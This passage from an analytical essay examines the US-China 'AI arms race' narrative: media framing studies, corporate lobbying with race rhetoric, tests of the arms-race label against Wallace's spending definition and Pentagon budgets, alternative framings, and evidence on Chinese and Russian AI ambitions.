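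*Mainframes* says even less about think tanks. Defense One and Foreign Affairs publish many think-tank authors, but the study did not include reports from CNAS, CSIS or the Belfer Center, or testimony to Congress. One report read by a Senate committee could matter more than a hundred news stories. To find out whether 2017 changed think-tank writing, someone would have to code those reports year by year and record which ones cite the two statements and why.

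CSET's *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) covered a much larger body of text the following year. It drew on about 7.9 million articles from 2012 to 2020, from 325 American sources in the LexisNexis news database, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. A program searched those 125,567 articles for the competition frame and three others. For competition, it looked for words such as "battle", "rivalry" or "strategic advantage" within 20 characters of a mention of AI.

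| Frame | What it describes | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year its share peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | A race between governments or companies | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World Without Work | AI replacing human labour | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | AI producing great wealth | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer Robots | Weapons that choose their own targets | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

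Competition was the most common of the four, and its share again peaked in 2015, then fell and levelled out. The high count in 2020, 728 uses, mostly reflects the growth of AI coverage. Its share that year was 1.3 per cent, close to the nine-year average of about 1.4 per cent. Together, the count and share imply about 56,000 AI articles in 2020, nearly half of the nine-year total.

Imbrie and colleagues concluded that general news outlets had converged on the competition frame while specialist ones diversified. Their evidence for convergence is mainly that the competition frame held steady while talk of killer robots and mass unemployment faded. They suggested that a hardening of foreign-policy writing between 2012 and 2015 may have spread to a wider public. Neither of the two studies tests this influence, and they use different methods and sources.

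The totals are also rough. More than 95 per cent of the AI articles contained none of the four frames, but in a sample of 250 of these, the researchers found six in which the program had missed a frame. At that rate, it would have missed about 3,000 articles in the whole collection, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found. The database also lacked The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, even though *Mainframes* opens with a 2018 Journal headline, "The New Arms Race in AI", as an example of the language CSET wanted to measure.

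The competition frame appeared most often in press releases distributed by PR Newswire, with 380 uses. This is weak evidence that companies were spreading the race story through their publicity, because PR Newswire supplied 28 per cent of all the AI articles and only about one in a hundred of its releases used the frame. The rate was closer to three in a hundred in Forbes and The New York Times. Many of the uses in press releases were also probably about beating commercial competitors. Imbrie and colleagues recommended that later researchers separate competition between states from competition between firms.

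*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews academic and policy writing and places the narrative within a wider revival of comparisons between today's US-China relations and the rivalry with the Soviet Union. On that account, race language about AI would have spread as US-China relations worsened, even without Putin's remarks to schoolchildren.

Some of the strongest signs that the race narrative had become settled date from well after 2017. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, wrote in 2023 that the AI race had grown from "a sporadic talking point" into an institutionalised position, with commissions, lobbying bodies and draft laws built around it. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), Paul Triolo, who had helped to analyse the 2017 plan for DigiChina, wrote that the narrative had intensified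 most in the previous three years, when generative AI was advancing quickly. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). In May 2025, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the Republican senator Ted Cruz said at a hearing that America "has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

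The two statements of 2017 added a named rival, a deadline and a memorable line to an existing argument. Both parties came to share that argument later, after relations with China worsened and AI became far more capable.

### The companies that carried the narrative

"When the chips are down", by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Transformer's editor Shakeel Hashim and two co-authors, makes the fullest case that industry spread the narrative. It calls technology companies "power brokers" in the supposed race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, date the paper to 28 April 2026. One of its co-authors presented much of the evidence in Transformer, describing how companies use the race to argue for lighter regulation, military contracts and public investment.

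Facebook's leaders were early to use the race frame against regulation. In April 2018 its head, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". A photographer captured his private notes for the hearing, which included an answer in case anyone proposed splitting up Facebook. The AI Now Institute quotes it as "break up strengthens Chinese companies". A year later his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, said that nobody was going to break up the Chinese firms.

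Trade associations began to use such remarks regularly as a defence. In 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper arguing that several competition bills in Congress would harm national security. Twelve former senior security officials followed with a similarly worded letter. Politico then found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to the large technology companies. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a federal privacy bill on similar grounds, saying the country was "in a global race with China to lead the world in AI".

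Defence suppliers used the narrative to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp of the software company Palantir said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. In the same period Scale AI won a $249 million Defense Department deal and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Both firms sell what the Pentagon was looking for, so they may have won the contracts without the warnings.

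In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace, according to a New Yorker report repeated by Transformer. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". It went much further than the State Council's plan, which set no goal of building AGI. Eight years later, in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in support of every proposal.

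The companies described China differently depending on the argument they were making. The AI Now Institute found that lobbyists in privacy debates described China as a place where companies use personal data without restraint, although Beijing was adding data-protection rules and fining its own technology giants. In the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, China could also be described as a country with too many rules. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes a speaker who wanted to "caution us against adopting regulations that China has put in place". The two descriptions conflict, but both supported leaving American companies alone, which is good evidence that people sometimes settled on that conclusion before considering the facts about China.

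Companies also cited the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic has called for tighter controls on exporting advanced chips, to stop China from building powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, replied that such controls were "misguided" and that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, while he was President Trump's adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, explained the narrative's popularity in Washington by saying, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

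This evidence shows that companies repeatedly used the narrative to their own advantage, but not that they invented it. Robert Work made the case at the Pentagon for an AI competition in 2015, and Allen and Chan wrote for an intelligence official, both before any of the corporate examples above. *Mainframes* found that the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department were among the main groups using the frame to motivate action. Its corpus ends in 2019, so it does not cover the larger lobbying campaigns that followed.

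Some of the people who spread the narrative had little to gain from it financially. Transformer attributes part of the Biden administration's thinking to CSET and the research organisation RAND, both of which Open Philanthropy funded because of concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Officials around President Biden came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance.

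### Sincere advocates and real ambitions

Defenders of the narrative can reply that a claim may be true even if it benefits the person making it. The critics partly concede this. Transformer allows that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and Rendall and colleagues think that some promoters probably believe what they say while others may be inflating the threat. They compare the technology industry with earlier groups that had privileged access to information, stood to gain from competitive policies and exaggerated foreign dangers. Such access makes sincerity hard to judge from outside, since a senator cannot easily check what an AI company says about its rivals' progress.

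There is better evidence that officials were sincere. In January 2025 reporters from the news site Axios described background conversations with Biden's senior staff, who did not expect to be named. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces the account. The officials talked about ethics, misinformation and job losses, but they were "unusually blunt in private" that every move aimed to keep China from getting to AI first. Officials who merely found the narrative convenient in public would have had less reason to repeat it in private, although officials also speak on background to shape coverage.

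China's ambitions were also real, and other parts of the government acted on the 2017 plan. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes how the industry ministry responded to the shortage of high-end chips identified in the plan by making chips for training machine-learning systems a priority. On 31 October 2018, Xi told a leadership study session that China must "occupy the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". American officials who concluded from these documents that China wanted to lead in AI were correct.

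Critics dispute a stronger claim. According to another passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, the story that the United States and China are racing to dominate the world started as "a fiction" and in important ways still is one. It adds that the existing race to AGI is mainly among companies based in the United States. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made a similar distinction in testimony before a House committee on 16 April 2026. He described a Chinese effort that runs from chips to finished applications, but said Chinese policymakers aimed to use AI to boost a wide range of industries and services, and "not to achieve AGI" (Brookings, 2026).

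## Whether the competition was an arms race

Many people who called the competition in AI an arms race, and many who denied it was one, never defined the term. In security studies, an arms race is a particular kind of military build-up, and scholars have ways of testing for one. For AI, the result depends heavily on which spending one counts, and it was clearer in 2021 than it is in 2026.

### Wallace's definition

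In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre used a definition of an arms race that the political scientist Michael Wallace published in 1979. It involves "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays" of two or more countries. Outlays are what a government actually spends. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, which doubles spending in 14 to 18 years. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or even 25 per cent. At 25 per cent, spending doubles in about three years.

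In an arms race, both sides have to build up at the same time. If one country rearms while its rival's budget rises at the usual pace, the two are not in an arms race.

The rivalry must also cause the growth. Wallace excluded increases that come from "domestic forces exogenous to this rivalry". A government that orders warships mainly to keep its shipyards open is not in an arms race, however fast its navy grows. This condition is the hardest to check, because officials and companies that want money for other reasons have a motive to cite the rival.

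Finally, the countries must have "roughly comparable" capabilities, so a superpower cannot have an arms race with a small state in this sense. Their foreign and defence policies must also be "heavily interdependent", so that each decides what to buy partly by watching the other.

Under this definition, a country that modernises its forces with a new technology is not automatically in an arms race, even if it has a particular competitor in mind. Other scholars set different thresholds, and some set none, but Scharre found that much of the literature shares the idea of a rapid rise in spending or forces above normal levels. The usual examples are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union. People could see who was ahead in such races by counting battleships, missiles or bombs, as James Lewis wrote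 for CEPA, a Washington think tank, but AI can't be counted that way.

### Scharre's spending test

Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions of comparable power and interdependent policies, but he rejected the label "arms race" because he judged military spending on AI far too low. Bloomberg Government, a research service, had identified about $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the US defence budget for 2020, roughly 0.7 per cent of a total of over $700 billion. Including private investment would make the figure much larger, but Scharre thought it would weaken the case for the word "arms", since most of that money does not go into weapons.

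Wallace asked how fast spending grows, while Scharre asked how large it is. A small sum can grow very quickly, but its size limits how much AI could add to total spending. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI research in a year, the whole budget would have grown by only 0.7 per cent as a result. AI spending would have had to rise by about $35 billion in one year, to eight times its level, to lift overall growth from a normal 5 per cent to the 10 per cent of an arms race. Scharre's conclusion was therefore sound for total outlays, which are what Wallace measures.

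AI spending alone gives a different result. Suppose the Pentagon's yearly request for AI rises from $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is growth of about 31 per cent a year, which is faster than the top rate Wallace associated with an arms race. Yet the extra $1 billion equals only 0.14 per cent of a $700 billion budget, and it adds about 0.05 percentage points a year to the growth of the total budget. People could correctly cite these figures either for or against the claim that there is an arms race.

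Spending on almost any new technology grows fast when armed forces begin to buy it, because it starts from nearly nothing. Fast early growth in one category of military spending is therefore not enough to distinguish an arms race from the ordinary modernisation that Wallace excluded. There is still a case for measuring a single category, since the race between Britain and Germany was mostly about battleships.

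Scharre repeated his argument in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He now put AI's share of the budget at about 1 per cent, again based on work by Bloomberg, and said the Defense Department had no good figure of its own. "That's not an arms race," he said of the 1 per cent. "That's not even a priority." Senior defence leaders said AI was their number one priority, but he thought their spending showed that it was the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft.

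### The budget request for 2027

Six months later the Defense Department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, asked for far more. The table below uses figures from the Department of War's *Overview* (2026) of its fiscal 2027 request. The growth rates are not adjusted for inflation.

| What is counted | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
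| Whole defence budget | $861.9bn | $1,009.1bn | $1,450.0bn | 17% | 44% |
| Regular yearly funding only | $848.3bn | $857.6bn | $1,100.0bn | 1% | 28% |

The gap between the two rows is mostly "mandatory" money, which Congress grants through a separate law outside the yearly budget process. One such law accounts for nearly all the growth in 2026. For 2027 the department assumed that Congress would pass another, worth $350 billion. The table shows what Congress lets the department commit, often for several years ahead, whereas Wallace counted what governments spent. Actual spending would therefore rise more slowly than these rates suggest. If Congress granted most of the request, growth in American military spending would probably still exceed Wallace's 10 per cent.

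AI's share of the request depends on what one counts as AI. The department asked for $58.5 billion for AI together with the networks that link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. It would spend $46 billion of this on an "AI Arsenal" of computing infrastructure, $6.8 billion on putting AI into existing platforms and systems, and $2.2 billion on research. The last two sums alone are 0.6 per cent of the request, slightly less than the share Scharre used for 2020. The full $58.5 billion is 4 per cent. Adding the $54 billion requested for autonomous and remotely operated systems brings the share to nearly 8 per cent and the total above the $102.2 billion for air power, the heading that includes Scharre's F-35.

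Growth rates are even less stable. One $4.2 billion line for AI infrastructure had no funding in 2025 or 2026, according to the military news site Defence Blog, so it has no meaningful growth rate. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, called the request the largest investment in drone and counter-drone warfare in American history (DefenseScoop, 2026). MyBaseGuide (2026), a website for military families, put the total for drones and associated technology at over $74 billion, about three times the previous level. Some of the headings overlap. The $14.4 billion for defence against drones appears in both the "Drone Dominance" programme and the total for counter-drone systems, so adding the two counts it twice.

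The most useful figure for total outlays is the $102.5 billion that the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", equal to about 10 per cent of the entire 2026 budget. If all of this were new money and the department spent it within a year, AI and drones alone could raise growth in American military spending to Wallace's threshold, which they could not have come close to doing in 2020. But the department describes most of the money as multi-year investment, and spread over four years it would add only about 2.5 percentage points a year. Without any of it, the 2027 request would still be 34 per cent above the 2026 budget, so AI and drones are a substantial part of the increase but not the main part.

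It is also unclear how much of the increase comes from rivalry with China. The department names deterring China as one of four main aims and requested $11.7 billion for its forces and exercises in the Indo-Pacific. Yet the largest part of the mandatory funding, $113.1 billion, is for the defence industrial base, which the department links to a "once-in-a-century revival of American industry". Other funds would clear a backlog of barracks repairs. The United States also had to pay for a war with Iran, and the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, noted that a separate request for those operations could include some of the weapons in the 2027 budget. Wallace would count some of these as causes outside the rivalry.

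An arms race needs at least two countries, and the figures for China are poor. CSET estimated in October 2021 that China's military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, but a single estimate cannot show growth. The defence budgets that Beijing announced for 2021 to 2024 rose by about 7 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, which is between the rates Wallace considered normal and those he considered an arms race. These budgets also leave out some military spending. On this evidence, the United States may be starting to spend at the pace of an arms race, but nobody has shown that China is doing the same.

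### Objections that do not depend on budgets

Some critics would reject the label regardless of budgets. John Mecklin wrote that AI "is not one technology but many" in *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, his introduction to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2019 special issue. Its uses include classifying, predicting and optimising. Heather Roff argued in the same issue that competition across all sectors of several economies, as well as in warfare, "is not really an arms race". She added that describing it in military terms could lead governments to policies that escalate rivalry and make conflict more likely.

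Roff claims that the arms-race label is inaccurate and that it can make the rivalry worse, and either claim could be true without the other. The first is hard to dispute for AI as a whole, though it has less force for a narrower subject such as armed drones. The second is a prediction about how governments respond to words, and it would need separate evidence.

Chris Demchak, who studies cyberspace, agreed with Roff in the same issue that AI competition was not in itself an arms race, but she saw China's drive for technological supremacy as a possible threat to free expression and democratic government around the world. She wrote that anyone worried about an AI arms race should worry more about how China's rise could disrupt the existing global order.

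In a 2019 law-journal article, *What is an 'Artificial Intelligence Arms Race' Anyway?*, the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro asked what the phrase meant. By then it could refer to autonomous weapons, as it had in the open letter of 2015, or to military budgets, rival companies or whole economies. The phrase is still ambiguous. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two AI races under way at once, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Evidence about the companies is a poor guide to whether Washington and Beijing are arming against each other, since an American laboratory may rush out a model to beat another American laboratory.

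Alexander Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, based their argument on American interests. They began with Andrew Yang's statement in a Democratic presidential debate that the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now". They called the arms-race frame "both wrong and counterproductive", though they agreed with Yang that China had real strengths in AI that Americans should take seriously. They compared anxiety about Chinese AI to earlier fears about the Soviet Union and Japan's economic rise, which they regarded as stand-ins for Americans' insecurity about their own country's power.

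Some critics of the arms-race frame thought it was wrong because AI is a bundle of techniques with no obvious endpoint, and because it would only incrementally improve existing military platforms for the foreseeable future. They also thought the frame was counterproductive because it would make cooperation harder to justify, since sharing data or software with Chinese researchers would look like arming an enemy, even for work on disaster response or pandemics. They wanted talks with China and Russia on AI safety and on the use of AI in nuclear command and control, and pointed out that the congressional commission whose warnings about China had been widely noticed had also recommended such talks.

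Their military forecast has held up less well than the rest of the argument. Drones and the software that guides them have since made more than an incremental difference to the war in Ukraine. But the harm they identified does not depend on that forecast. The arms-race label does not rule out talks, since Washington and Moscow negotiated over nuclear weapons during the Cold War, an undoubted arms race, but it does make ordinary scientific exchange harder to defend.

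Lewis objected to the motives behind the phrase as well as its accuracy. He wrote that people usually declare an arms race to press for more spending, criticise whoever is in office or demand measures against some risk. He saw AI as a software tool "not easily made lethal", and its development as mainly a business competition in which revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of success. He noted that nobody had talked about an "internet arms race" 25 years earlier, although the internet had changed a great deal. The comparison is fair for commercial AI but weaker for the 2027 request, in which a defence ministry asks for tens of billions of dollars for its own computing infrastructure.

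Incentives offer another test of the label. In a typical arms race, each side does better by building, whatever the other side does, and both end up worse off. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that AI has this structure, because going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". She concedes that this is hard to get across when the people involved say they are racing and visibly hurry. She answers that chess champions may be playing chess aggressively without being in a chess tournament. Observers cannot tell from behaviour alone what the players would gain by winning. If AI could harm whoever acquires it, a country might do better to slow down even if its rival did not. Budgets could then grow at 25 per cent a year and meet Wallace's definition, even though the countries lacked the usual reason for joining an arms race.

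### The case for keeping the term

Michael Horowitz defended a looser use of the phrase in 2018. In CNAS's "The Algorithms of August", he predicted many arms races, in which countries would develop algorithms for particular military tasks or borrow them from companies. These races would look unfamiliar partly because private firms in North America had invested between $15 billion and $23 billion in AI in 2016, more than ten times what the US government spent on unclassified AI programmes. During the Cold War, government money had often come first, and companies had built on the results. Horowitz also expected countries such as Canada, France and Singapore to make progress of their own, which would give more governments a stake in regulating AI but also reasons to act alone.

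This version avoids Roff's objection because it does not treat AI as a single weapon. It also draws attention to particular contests that a total budget doesn't show, such as the one between drones and the systems that shoot them down. But it may include too much. If two rivals each buy software to plan aircraft maintenance, Horowitz's description could apply, but Wallace would call it modernisation. In a 2021 CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre treated fears of an "AI arms race" as exaggerated.

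Scharre allowed for another use of the phrase, from biology. In 1979, the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described arms races in nature as "an unstable runaway escalation" of adaptation and counter-adaptation. As prey become better camouflaged, predators become better at detecting them, and neither gains for long. This definition does not depend on spending. Scharre thought it fitted a possible "arms race in speed", in which each side automates more of its decisions because the other has done so. Both would react faster, but neither would gain an advantage. He considered this form of the security dilemma a real danger, even though he rejected the arms-race label in its usual sense.

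The war in Ukraine offers some support for the biological version. Operators control most drones there by radio, and jamming can cut the link. Onboard AI makes a drone less dependent on the link, which gives the defender a reason to find another way to stop it. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, reports that Ukrainian producers now measure product cycles in weeks. But Ukraine and Russia are already at war, so their adapting to each other doesn't show that the United States and China are doing the same in peacetime.

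Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and documentary film-maker, makes the fullest recent case for the term. He argues that military power, leaving aside nuclear weapons, will depend on four things:

- the capacity to manufacture drones
- AI systems and the infrastructure to run them
- data from real combat to train those systems
- the political and organisational ability to use all this despite resistance from established interests

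He thinks remaining a superpower will take investment comparable to what the United States and the Soviet Union spent on nuclear weapons. He reasons that people cannot direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day or respond in time to a mass attack by drones or hypersonic missiles. Falling chip prices also make it cheap to put AI in every drone. A weapon without a crew can be smaller and cheaper, and it does not have to return.

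His evidence is mostly from Ukraine. He reports that Ukrainian forces carried out more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025, about a third of them against Russian personnel, and that drones now cause 70 to 80 per cent of Russian casualties. This seriously challenges the claims that AI is hard to make lethal and will bring only incremental change. It is less clear how much of the effect comes from AI. Scharre said in October 2025 that people still controlled most of the drones in Ukraine remotely and that the drones were not really working together.

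Ferguson's figures also fit Wallace's definition badly. One of his main complaints is that the United States has not built up. He writes that in December 2025 the Pentagon planned to raise military drone production to 300,000 by 2027, roughly one-twentieth of Ukraine's output. He expects Chinese manufacturers to make between 8 million and 15 million drones in 2026, but that figure does not separate military drones from civilian ones. He describes a contest that he thinks the United States ought to enter, so "arms race" in his title is closer to a recommendation than to a description of what both countries are doing. He also discloses holdings in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI start-ups, which could benefit if governments took his advice.

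### Technology race and other alternatives

Critics of the "arms race" label have proposed several replacements. Scharre thought countries might well be in a technology race, a competition to adopt AI across a whole economy. This follows from treating AI as a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, has uses in most industries. He expected the larger long-term advantages to come from civilian uses, because productivity gains compound from year to year.

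His historical example is the industrial revolution. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by 7 per cent in Russia. In 1790 China had about a third of the world's manufacturing and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe had 62 per cent and China 6 per cent. Economic strength became military strength, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land. Calling the competition a "technology race" rather than an "arms race" therefore does not necessarily imply lower stakes.

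An arms race and a technology race would look different. In a classic arms race, military budgets rise sharply within a few years, and often neither side gains much on the other. In a technology race, military budgets may stay flat while a productivity gap opens over decades, and the country that adopts the technology widely may keep its advantage for a long time. To tell them apart, one would compare defence spending and weapons stocks with how many factories, hospitals and offices use AI and whether they produce more as a result.

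Scharre applied the idea to the military in the 2025 interview, describing an "adoption competition". He supposed that the best American laboratories were six to twelve months ahead of the best Chinese ones. He argued that if the US military is five or even ten years behind the newest AI, a one-year lead makes no difference to it. The advantage will go to the armed forces that work out how to use the technology, as armies once had to do with the tank. On this view, a larger budget would help only if the organisation also changed. The $46 billion AI Arsenal could test the idea, since it would give the Pentagon a great deal of computing power without necessarily changing how units train, buy or fight.

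Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND divided the competition further in 2025, arguing in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* that the United States was in at least five distinct races with China.

| Race | What it is about | American position, according to Kahl and Mitre |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Being first to AGI | A narrow lead, with China's best models only months behind |
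| National security | Getting AI into military and intelligence work | Slow procurement and resistance to change, while China can move commercial technology into its forces more easily |
| The economy | Spreading AI through industry and services while managing lost jobs | Strong in software, behind China in manufacturing and industrial robots |
| The global "tech stack" | Supplying other countries with chips, data centres and standards | Focused on wealthy partners, which leaves poorer countries to subsidised Chinese systems |
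| The race to the bottom | Rivals cutting corners on safety | A race to avoid, through narrow cooperation with China |

Their most useful prediction is that a country can win one of these races and lose others. The United States could reach AGI first and still fall behind because its factories, armed forces and foreign customers did not use American AI. Washington usually imagines a single race to AGI, which excludes that outcome. The races also need different remedies. Export controls on chips may protect a lead in innovation, but they don't retrain workers or speed up military procurement.

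Suppose a Chinese company released a model equal to the best American one. By Wallace's definition, the release would be evidence of an arms race only if military spending in both countries then jumped. In a technology race, the release would matter little if American businesses were adopting AI faster than Chinese ones. Kahl and Mitre would count it as a setback in one of five races. People who think the race to AGI is the only one that matters would see the United States losing its lead.

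Kahl and Mitre's scheme has a drawback that Lewis identified in talk of an AI race generally. There are so many statistics, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that a careful selection can support almost any story. An official who wants more money can nearly always find one of the five races that the country is losing. Kahl and Mitre also keep much of the older frame. They assume that China is competing for the same things when they warn that losing the races beyond innovation could mean ceding global leadership, prosperity and military security to Beijing.

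## Whether China and Russia were racing

Kahl and Mitre took for granted that China wanted the same things from AI as the United States did. The second step of the race argument rests on that assumption, and on a similar one about Russia. A government that was racing would probably show three signs:

- It would declare a goal of being first.
- It would concentrate money, chips and skilled people on that goal, as the United States did in the Manhattan Project, its secret wartime programme to build an atomic bomb.
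- It would react to its rival's moves, speeding up or changing course when the rival did.

Each sign is weak alone. Governments announce many goals they never fund, and they can hide the ones they care about most. They may spend heavily on AI just to raise productivity at home, or react to a rival only to avoid defeat. The signs also have to concern the same goal. If one government wants robots in its factories and another wants superintelligence, both can spend heavily without racing each other. Rendall and colleagues also look for the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and in 2026 they did not yet see either at that level.

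### Russia

Putin's sentence about ruling the world set no goal for Russia, and his government's later goals were modest and lower than those China's planners had set in 2017. The national AI strategy he approved in October 2019, which ran to 2030, aimed for Russia to join the group of leading countries. That fits his remark in May 2019 about becoming one of the "key platforms" for research.

Russia also lacked the means to lead in AI. Its best-known AI developers, the search company Yandex and the state-controlled bank Sberbank, have never had the money or computing power of Google or Alibaba. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments restricted its access to advanced chips, and many of its programmers emigrated. Russia reacted to its rivals in one field, military robotics, where its generals talked of fully robotic units while the Pentagon worked on its Third Offset strategy.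 That is evidence of military competition, but it does not suggest that Russia expected to lead the world in AI.

In 2017 some American analysts still ranked Russia beside China. O'Connor's Newsweek article, *U.S. Is Losing to Russia and China in War for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), reported on a study by Robert Work, who had left the Pentagon that year, and the data-analysis company Govini. They wrote that the American military could "lead the coming revolution, or fall victim to it". O'Connor's opening sentence makes a weaker claim than the headline, that the United States "risks falling behind". By June 2026 Niall Ferguson counted only two superpowers in the race between states, and all five races that Kahl and Mitre describe are with China.

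Although Russia was a minor competitor, Putin supplied the frame's best-known sentence, partly because he spoke more bluntly than Chinese leaders did. They set out their aims in the language of planning, and phrases like "primary AI innovation center" were hard to use in headlines. Putin said briefly on television that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He had annexed Crimea three years earlier, so readers could easily imagine him trying to do so.

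His country's weakness probably also shaped what he said, since a leader who expects others to control a technology has good reason to call that control dangerous. He named no country, so writers could apply his description of what the winner would gain to a rival with a better chance of winning.

### Chinese military writing

China had the resources that Russia lacked, and its officers wrote about AI with some urgency. Kania's *Battlefield Singularity*, published on 28 November 2017, drew on a wide range of publicly available Chinese sources, including government plans, news reports, technical papers and articles by military scholars. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) expected today's "informatized" warfare, which depends on information technology, to give way to "intelligentized" warfare, which would depend just as much on AI. Some PLA thinkers foresaw a battlefield "singularity",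 when combat would move too fast for human thought to keep up.

Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the military's science and technology commission, expected AI to change how units fought, what equipment they used and how commanders organised them. He urged the PLA to seize the chance, warning, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!"

Much of this was a reaction to American work. After AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the PLA held high-level seminars on the match, and influential strategists concluded that AI could take part in wartime decisions. PLA researchers also followed the Third Offset closely. According to Kania, they feared a "technological surprise attack" and another "generational gap" like the one that opened when the PLA fell behind in information technology. They studied Deep Green, a Pentagon research project on software to help commanders plan.

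Kania thought the PLA's aim had also changed. Since the 1990s it had looked for weapons that exploited weaknesses in American forces, but now it hoped to overtake the United States in fields where nobody yet had a decisive lead.

Kania found some working systems in addition to the writing. Liu Zhong's team at the National University of Defense Technology had worked since 2006 on making command systems more automated, and by December 2015 some units had received a new version of the system, at least on trial. In September 2017 an AI program beat human teams seven games to one in a national war-gaming final. Liu's project began ten years before AlphaGo's victory, so American advances cannot explain all of the PLA's interest.

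This is good evidence that Chinese officers saw the United States as the rival to match, but it has limits, most of which Kania pointed out:

- The report covered only narrow AI, so it contains no evidence about a race to AGI.
- Kania found no official PLA strategy for AI and thought that officers probably disagreed with one another.
- Nobody outside could credibly estimate the PLA's total spending on AI.
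- The PLA was still in the early stages of "speculation and experimentation", and its researchers admitted that they lacked the combat data that learning systems need.

Chinese and Russian officers who write for military journals have an interest in bigger budgets and promotion, as their counterparts in Washington do. A general's call to get ahead in AI is therefore weaker evidence of a race than an AI system his units use every day.

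The press simplified the report. The Next Web's *China inches toward AI supremacy as US continues to ignore science* (2017) reported that China was "no longer a distant second in the AI arms race" and that the American lead would last another five years. In the report's summary, Kania had mentioned arms-race dynamics as a possible danger if competition intensified, and had recommended that Washington look for ways to reduce that danger.

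The Chinese military remained interested in AI. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in a study for the research organisation CNA, surveyed 52 articles published between October 2017 and December 2020 by outlets tied to the Communist Party, the government and the PLA. They found that the PLA still pictured a future battlefield dominated by AI and autonomous weapons. However, like Kania's report, the survey is better evidence of what officers imagined than of what China was building.

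### Ding's measure of Chinese capacity

Four months after Kania's report, Ding (2018), a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to measure China's strength in AI. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, he identified four drivers of AI progress and estimated China's and the United States' shares of the world total for each, using whatever figures he could find for both countries. He averaged each country's four shares into an "AI Potential Index", on which a country that controlled all the world's AI would score 100.

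| Driver | What Ding counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip production, and funding for makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8% | 46.2% |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts, and presentations at a leading conference | 16.8% | 37.3% |
| Commercial sector | AI companies, and investment in them | 25.9% | 41.1% |
| Index score | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

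China scored about half the American level and led only in data. Some Chinese executives argued that data would matter most, so Ding calculated how heavily data would have to be weighted for China to match the United States. He put it at more than four times the weight of each other driver, and the figures in the table give just over five times.

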